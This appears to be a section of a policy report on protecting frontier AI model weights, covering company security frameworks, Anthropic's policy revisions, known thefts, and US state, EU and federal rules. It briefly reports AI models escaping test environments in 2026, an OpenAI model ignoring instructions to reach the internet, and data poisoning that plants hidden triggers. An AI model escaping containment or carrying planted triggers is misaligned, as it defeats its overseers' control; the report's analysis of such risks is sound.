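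Waiting for a trigger can also delay protection too long, because a developer usually confirms what a model can do by testing it, and by then the weights exist and could be stolen. OpenAI addresses this by requiring appropriate security controls during the development of a model with High capability, not only at release. xAI's published threshold for biological and chemical misuse is that its model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. That is a reasonable test of a product, but it is irrelevant to theft, because a thief can retrain the model to answer all of them.

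Outside checks of how developers protect weights are rare. OpenAI lists independent security audits among its controls, while Microsoft relies on internal audit and oversight by its board. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether its security would stop an attack. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not commit to regular outside audits of their weight security.

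Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development, so an outsider could rarely say that a company had broken a commitment.

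Some of those low scores are to be expected in a young industry. The researchers also assessed written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. But they calculated that a developer that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies therefore had not made commitments that at least one competitor had made.

### How Anthropic changed its promises

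A company can revise a voluntary promise whenever it likes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that several measured their own risk against that of competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly. Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because it publishes a log of them with its reasons.

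Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. ASL-3 applied to models that could seriously help someone make a weapon. In October 2024 the company replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 measures with a more outcome-based standard and clarified which attackers it covered. The web page recording these revisions (Anthropic, 2026) also lists controls that the company was planning at the time and described as non-binding. They included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, and decoy weight files that would raise an alarm if an intruder touched them.

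On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 security standard covers. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company applied the standard as a precaution because it thought its newest models were increasingly likely to need it.

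Anthropic gives two reasons for the exclusion in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first is that the weapons danger it was concerned about involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a "jailbreak" (a trick that defeats the model's refusals) than from theft. The second is that few employees were capable of stealing the weights, so they added little to the risk. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

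The first reason is weaker than it looks, because an insider who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model, as happened with Llama. A developer can block a jailbreak within days of discovering it but cannot withdraw a leaked file. The second reason depends on those few employees being trustworthy, which an employer cannot know for certain.

The wording also left room for a dispute about cloud companies, whose data centres hold many of Anthropic's weights. If a cloud engineer with lasting access to those machines counts as an insider, the standard doesn't require Anthropic to protect against a sophisticated one. If the engineer counts as an outsider, the standard may require Anthropic to keep them out, which is very difficult when they work on the machines. Critics and defenders of the company read the text differently, and only Anthropic had the authority to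 settle the question.

The largest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old policy, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had tied each level of capability to the protections it would need, and had committed to pause development if it could not provide them. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which apply regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace top weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends industry-wide security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons models. For models that could automate AI research, it promises ambitious security research projects and detailed logging of its own AI development, but no particular security level.

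The company argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points can be true. A company has most reason to abandon the voluntary commitments that put it at the greatest disadvantage in a race, and other people may already have acted on them.

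Better security at one AI developer is worthwhile, but it does not prevent theft of equally capable models from rivals that remain easy targets. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, a thief needs only one of them, and each developer independently has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The thief then has a 36% chance of success. That chance falls to about 22% if one developer cuts its own risk to 2%, and to 4% if both do. With five such developers, one company's improvement lowers the thief's chance only from 67% to 60%. The example does not apply when one developer is clearly ahead, because its rivals then have nothing as valuable to steal.

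Anthropic has made separate commitments for two such situations. If it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but commercial pressure would be greatest in that situation.

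The policy has achieved some things. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the rewrite, argues that ASL-3 proved feasible and that the company's example led competitors to adopt similar frameworks. It also says that public goals act as a "forcing function" that helps managers win staff and money for security against commercial priorities. Outsiders cannot measure that effect, but the timing of ASL-3 is consistent with it, because the new protections were running when the company released the model that might need them.

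### Where security stood in December 2026

In its second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic describes its weight security more openly than most developers do. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security specialist's summary, the protections target cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, while sophisticated insiders and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws remain out of scope. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop such attackers.

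The report lists ten controls. For example, two people must approve access to weights, staff with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour, and there is a limit on how quickly data can leave. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but removed them from the public version without indicating which six, so readers cannot judge whether the limitations matter.

Anthropic also expects protecting weights to get harder. New data centres from different suppliers give attackers more targets, and models are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as the company vets customers more strictly and makes it harder to copy a model's abilities from its answers.

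That summer, Anthropic had a model for internal use only that was more capable than any it had released. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls Anthropic's report welcome and unusually frank, but considers ASL-3 inadequate for such a model. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the report but did not. Anthropic has promised such a review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

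On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or slightly below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, said neither was fully at SL3. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes her as saying this is well below what it takes to keep out a country like China.

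Press accounts omit who carried out the assessments, when, and against which version of RAND's scale. The date and version matter because RAND published its full controls for SL3 only in late August, so a company that began introducing them immediately could still have fallen short of SL3 in December without being negligent. But RAND had published its outline of the levels in 2024, and the finding is consistent with what Anthropic had admitted about itself in August. Neither company seems likely to be close to SL4, which Anthropic recommends for the most dangerous models.

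Neither company disputed the rating in its replies reported in the press. Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and called the protection of the most powerful models a matter of national security. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Experts told the Financial Times the companies needed more help from the US government, which has classified information about foreign hackers.

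Better security would require the companies to isolate systems, check their suppliers more closely and restrict what employees can see. Rosen said these measures could slow the companies' work. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has written letters about the theft of model weights. Such letters can draw attention to the problem, but a single member of Congress cannot compel a reply.

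### Known thefts and leaks

The press accounts contain no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models, but this is only mildly reassuring because such thefts often stay hidden. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The breach became widely known only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

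An insider carried out the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models. He pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors said that during this time he took a senior role at one Chinese technology company and founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office so that he would appear to be at work. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

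Ding took designs, not weights, so monitoring only the weight files would not have caught him. His case shows how long an insider can go unnoticed at a company with an experienced security team. He had finished most of the copying before Google signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and Google began investigating him only that December. Trade-secret law is binding and carries prison terms, but it did not deter him. However, that law punishes the thief and does not require the employer to make theft difficult.

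Other cases also involved people who had some legitimate access. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of one of its models. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential material around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label its training data had exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key, which let them use several models without authorisation. They had access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks, but nobody took any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and closed the access within 90 minutes.

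Insider cases may be over-represented in the public record, because an employer can identify and sue a former employee, while a foreign intelligence service may never be caught. Even so, these cases make it harder to justify leaving sophisticated insiders out of a security standard.

### What companies have given up voluntarily

The best evidence for self-regulation is that developers have put security ahead of product work without a legal order. In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and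 set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

If each engineer costs $500,000 a year (an assumed figure), moving 150 of them for three months costs about $19 million, not counting the delayed products. Anthropic evidently thought that L, its own loss from a breach, was large enough to justify the expense. Its competitors have the same reason to spend. Self-interest can therefore lead a developer to do much more than the minimum, although it did not lead Anthropic to defend against major states.

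After AI models escaped test environments at several companies in mid-2026, developers also slowed some of their research. Anthropic suspended some evaluations and riskier kinds of training while it improved containment and monitoring. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes mainly keep models from escaping, but weights are also harder to steal from a cluster without an internet connection.

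On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. In a reply to the Financial Times a few days later, Anthropic cited this delay, the transfer of dozens of staff to security work and strict new limits on the use of its development computers, according to ynet's Hebrew-language report *חשש בארה"ב*.

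Postponing a flagship model during a close race is a serious sacrifice, and a company that cared only about appearances could have made a smaller one. But six weeks is short compared with the six to twelve months that RAND allows for reaching SL3, and with the years that SL5 would take. The company also chose how long to wait and will decide whether the improvements are good enough to resume, and no outside body has to agree to either decision.

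Developers that act voluntarily can also be slow to disclose incidents. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after the model ignored instructions and reached the internet, then restored it once the company had improved its safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that no law required OpenAI to withdraw the model, and that the company apparently waited at least ten weeks before telling the public. During that time, other developers could not learn from the incident.

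Anthropic does not argue that promises are enough. In its policy, it says the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must justify their safety and whether their arguments are adequate. The company has also called for a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development.

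## What the law already requires of AI developers and data centres

By December 2026, California had a law in force that mentions the security of AI weights, New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, and the European Union had begun to enforce its own. The state laws require a developer to publish a security plan and follow it, but let the developer decide how strong the plan is. The European law requires a level of security that it describes only as "adequate". US federal policy has concentrated on who may use the most capable models and chips.

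### State laws that hold developers to their own plans

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. A California State Senate press release describes the law as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments.

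SB 53 sets no minimum for that protection. A company could comply with a plan to stop only amateurs, as long as it carried the plan out. It can also weaken the plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In May 2025, eight days before a major release, Anthropic decided to stop covering sophisticated insiders in its plan. SB 53 would probably have allowed this, because the company published the change and its reasons.

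Under the law, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that ignores its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The law covers false statements even where no government money is involved, which the False Claims Act does not. But no inspector checks whether the developer's statements are true, so the attorney general will depend heavily on employees to report violations. The law protects safety staff from retaliation if they do, but unlike the False Claims Act, it doesn't offer them a share of the penalty.

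California's maximum fine of $1 million is also small for these companies. In the earlier example, a $20 million security measure was worth buying only if the owner expected a penalty of at least $10 million. California's fine would change that decision only if a court counted many separate violations. The law may even encourage developers to make vague promises, because a breach of "appropriate" access controls is much harder to prove than a breach of a promise that two people will approve every use of the weights.

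The reporting duty has a larger gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft under that heading until somebody was hurt. A laboratory that loses a select agent must report the loss immediately, whether or not anyone falls ill. Early warning matters at least as much for weights, because the thief can make more copies within hours.

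The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses the same size thresholds and the same narrow definition of a reportable theft. It requires developers to describe their security practices "in detail" and to report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates a register: before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement of its owners, offices and contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. The Act doesn't require developers to list the data centres that hold their weights, though the office can ask for more information.

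The same amendments delayed enforcement until January 2027 and cut New York's maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer's first violation can now cost it up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and any later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

Illinois has gone further by requiring an outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. From January 2028 a large developer must publish a framework like California's and hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result.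 The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Gujarat's factories had the same freedom when their auditors were passing plants that broke the pollution limits. The Illinois law also has no provision for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's checks. The audit checks the developer against its own framework, so a company with a weak plan could get an excellent report. But an auditor who looked at the access logs could discover that a published safeguard did not exist, which no one outside the company can do under the California law.

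The federal government could still override all three laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main federal attempts to override state laws so far has been a statute. The original version of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors is now rewriting it to allow stricter state laws.

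### Europe's duty to reach an adequate level

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so the duty covers the data centre as well as the model weights. Because the security must be adequate, a company that follows a weak security plan can still break the law. The duty has applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

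A Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 partly explains what "adequate" means. A company that signs its safety and security chapter must set a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do. The code lists measures for reaching the goal, such as a register of every device and location that holds weights, encryption, background checks on people with access, and outside security reviews, but a company may substitute others that work equally well. The code also counts the theft of weights as a serious incident, even if nobody has been hurt, and the company must normally report it within five days.

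Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and would have to show by other means that its security is adequate. The code's status is similar to that of BMBL under the select agent rules.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them, as *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence and security institute, explains. These powers are better suited to finding out what a model can do than to checking physical security at a data centre, and they include no routine right to enter the building. RUSI also says that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

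The possible fines are much larger than the American ones, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

Nobody can yet say what level of security those fines will enforce. Anthropic has said that no frontier developer can currently stop the most capable state attackers. If a leading developer should expect such attackers, either every leading developer is in breach or "adequate" security does not require stopping them. The Commission will have to decide, and a company that disagrees can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The duty applies to models on the European market, so it is less clear how it covers a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

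| Law | Who is covered | Duty on weights | Outside check | Highest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a plan | None required | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Publish and follow a detailed plan | None required | $1 million, then $3 million | Enforcement starts January 2027 |
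| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Publish and follow a plan | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million | Plan and audit required from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Reach an adequate level of security | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |

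### The export rule that would have covered weights

The US government came close to regulating weights directly in January 2025, when the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt.

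The rule also sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could import. A company that wanted to build large data centres in the middle tier could apply to become a "validated end user", which required meeting conditions on physical security, cybersecurity and staff. Because data centre operators wanted the chips badly, the government could make them pay for guards and vetting even though it had no power over the buildings.

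Companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, arguing that it would stifle American innovation and insult countries in the lower tiers. The formal withdrawal came only in November 2026 and covered both the country tiers and the validated end-user programme, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule never produced evidence on whether its security conditions would have worked.

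It would have left a large gap in any case, because export rules govern lawful transfers and a licence requirement doesn't stop theft. A developer that kept all its weights in Virginia would have faced no new security standard.

### What now governs chips and foreign data centres

For 18 months nothing replaced the withdrawn rule. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in data centres elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for the chips rose in neighbouring countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, which built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

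The Commerce Department moved to end this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's preferred term for AI. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The amount is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

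The rule also applies to chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs authorisation if it later starts serving such a customer. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. Katten warns that if a buyer refuses to provide this information, the supplier will be presumed to know of a forbidden use. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

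These duties concern who uses the chips, so a data centre could check its customers perfectly and still store an American developer's weights on a badly guarded server. The rule may make it harder to run a stolen model, but the 750-chip threshold is high for that purpose. A hypothetical one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so 750 chips could run about 46 copies at once. The limit is therefore only a minor obstacle to using a stolen model, though it is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model.

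The rule may also be open to legal challenge. The department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it believed it needed one.

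Direct chip sales to China have meanwhile become legally easier. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Leaders of both parties in the House want chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. One candidate for inclusion, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

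### Washington's voluntary tests and compulsory letter

According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the White House reportedly considered compulsory reviews while preparing an executive order on frontier models that spring but dropped the idea, and on 21 May President Trump postponed signing because he feared the order would slow American companies down. The order he signed on 2 June invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

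A classified test of a model's hacking ability determines whether the order covers that model. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the order expressly disclaims any intention to create a licensing or preclearance scheme. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the early access it gives the government. Those conditions would protect a model while officials examine it, but they set no standard for the developer's own servers in the months before.

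Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued a binding order under export-control law. It required Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government was concerned about a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. RUSI reports that Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to avoid compliance problems. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

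OpenAI faced similar pressure before a release. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group vetted by the federal government, but said this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

In early July US officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with developers. The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Washington mainly wanted to keep advanced systems from helping the military or intelligence services of China, Russia and other adversaries. Stolen weights would be at least as useful to those services as a public product, but the standards under discussion dealt with benchmarks, timetables and who could have access.

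The White House finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework tests models' ability to hack, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive.

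On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed another voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Participating companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test. The accord's controls mainly concern how models behave, such as whether they hack into systems they should leave alone. An auditor could also examine how weights are protected, but the accord sets no penalty for a company that declines to pay for this.

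The June letter to Anthropic came closest to addressing insider risk, because it cut off some of the company's own staff. But the criterion was nationality, with no assessment of whether any of them posed a risk, and the purpose was to stop people from using the models. None of these federal measures requires a particular level of security against weight theft.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

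Several commentators say the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the executive order had in practice created compulsory pre-approval, and cited the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI as proof. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took OpenAI's delay as a sign that the government was not singling out Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the August framework also amounts to licensing.

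There is a strong legal argument against reading the order as a licensing scheme. Just Security points out that the order invokes no statute that would let the president create one, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. A developer can in principle release a model without submitting it for testing. The clearest cases of pressure date from a single month, and a company may submit a model simply because it values the government's expertise or hopes for federal contracts.

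But a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product within days of its launch will treat a request differently from ordinary advice. Export-control law gives officials the power to stop foreign access, which for a global business can mean withdrawing the product entirely. The tests are therefore more than non-binding guidance for any developer that expects officials to use that power again. They still lack most of what makes a licence useful for security. AI developers have no published conditions to meet, unlike holders of select agents, who know what they must do to keep their registration.

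The administration has some reason for secrecy, since publishing a hacking test could help developers train their models to pass it. But it could do as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its design basis threat, and publish what it expects of developers while keeping the test questions classified.

Without a published standard, each company negotiates alone. RUSI argues that this leaves developers more exposed to political pressure, because they have no agreed rule to cite when they want to refuse. The lack of a standard also makes it hard to tell whether a decision was made for security reasons or out of a grudge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June action had more to do with the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models than with any danger they posed. That may be unfair, but nobody can check because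 officials have published no criteria. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions that create major uncertainty for the industry.

Uncertainty about what the government will require is especially harmful to the protection of weights, because the strongest measures take years to build. A developer can delay a release within hours of a government request, but it would need years of notice to meet an SL5 requirement. Delaying a release can also make the weights more valuable to a thief. While officials decide whether the public may use a model, its weights are already on the developer's servers, and the model may be more capable than anything a foreign rival can buy.

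## Choosing rules for model weights and compute

Most of the evidence on security rules comes from laboratories, chemical plants and power stations. AI developers differ from these facilities in what they hold, who wants to steal it and how many of them there are, so some of the earlier lessons apply more strongly to them and others less strongly.

### How far the comparison carries

When Texas A&M hid its infections, the regulator could still close the laboratories until they were safe. Closing a developer after a theft would not recover the copied weights. Inspections and mock thefts before a loss are therefore more useful for weights than for pathogens, while penalties and reporting duties that take effect afterward are less useful. Prompt reporting still helps because other developers may share the weakness that the thief exploited.

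Hospitals and chemical plants mostly plan for criminals and terrorists, but the most dangerous attackers of AI developers are foreign states. This strengthens the case for government vetting, because a government is far more likely than a company to know whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited. Relying on fines makes less sense, because if no developer can yet reach SL5, fining one for falling short doesn't make the weights safer. US nuclear regulation makes plants responsible for stopping the attackers that private guards can reasonably be expected to repel, and leaves the rest to the state. A rule for weights could similarly require developers to meet SL3 now and SL4 later, with the security agencies sharing the work of protection beyond the required level.

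Methods of attack and defence change within months, which is a reason to avoid detailed rules that take years to revise. Mitch and colleagues report that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and that some plants found the standards no longer relevant to them. Rules drafted by industry are not necessarily better, since the grid operators' own cybersecurity standards omitted some recognised best practice. The nuclear approach, which combines a binding duty with technical details that officials can revise quickly, suits AI better than either of these approaches.

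Frontier developers are also few, rich and mostly known. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the number that matter at five to ten. An inspectorate could visit each of them every year, and it would not have to rely on chance discoveries like the one in Reedley, where a code enforcement officer noticed a garden hose. The office that enforces the US health records law at one point had as few as 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. The same number of inspectors would allow six for each of ten AI developers. The cost to small companies, which helped to halt outside assessments of defence contractors, matters much less here. But a government that regulates so few companies may also be a customer that depends on them, as the British environment department depended on the laboratory at Pirbright.

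Data centres are large and fixed, so inspectors know where to go. In 2024 Belfield projected that the largest training run of 2030 might need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. He suggests that auditors could send cryptographic challenges to random chips, which would have to respond within a set time. A late response might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, though the check would not reveal the content of the work. This would help find hidden developers, but it would not show whether the weights were well guarded. Weights are portable, since a one-terabyte file fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A licence for the building therefore has to come with rules on who can copy files out of it.

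### What published weights change

Several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. In July 2026, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described DeepSeek and Zhipu as approaching frontier-class capabilities. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers.

Near-frontier models that anyone can download reduce the value of guarding closed ones. Suppose a downloadable model matches each closed model three months after the closed model's release. After that release, guarding the closed model delays a thief by at most three months. But if the developer uses the model internally for four months before releasing it, a thief who takes it on the first day has it seven months before a matching model is published.

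How much that delay helps depends on the danger. Defenders can use seven months to find and repair software flaws before criminals have a model that exploits them. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because the dangerous ability becomes public anyway and stays public. It may help most with a model that can automate AI research, since a state that stole one could spend the seven months building something better. The case for SL4 or SL5 is therefore strongest for unreleased models, especially those furthest ahead of anything published.

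Guarding weights also protects against tampering. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe an attacker who secretly alters a coding model so that it inserts subtle flaws into American software. Publishing an equally good model would not protect the customers who use the altered one. Access controls and tamper-proof logs help against both theft and tampering, but they are not enough, because an attacker can also plant text on public websites that the developer later uses for training. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to create a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

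If a security law ignored publication, one developer might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars guarding a model while a competitor lawfully gave away an equally capable one. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably still outweighed the added risks, but said this could change. Lawmakers who think a model is dangerous enough to need SL4 would have to decide whether its developer may publish it. They could not decide this for developers in China, so foreign publication limits what any domestic security rule can achieve.

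### RAND's comparison of regimes

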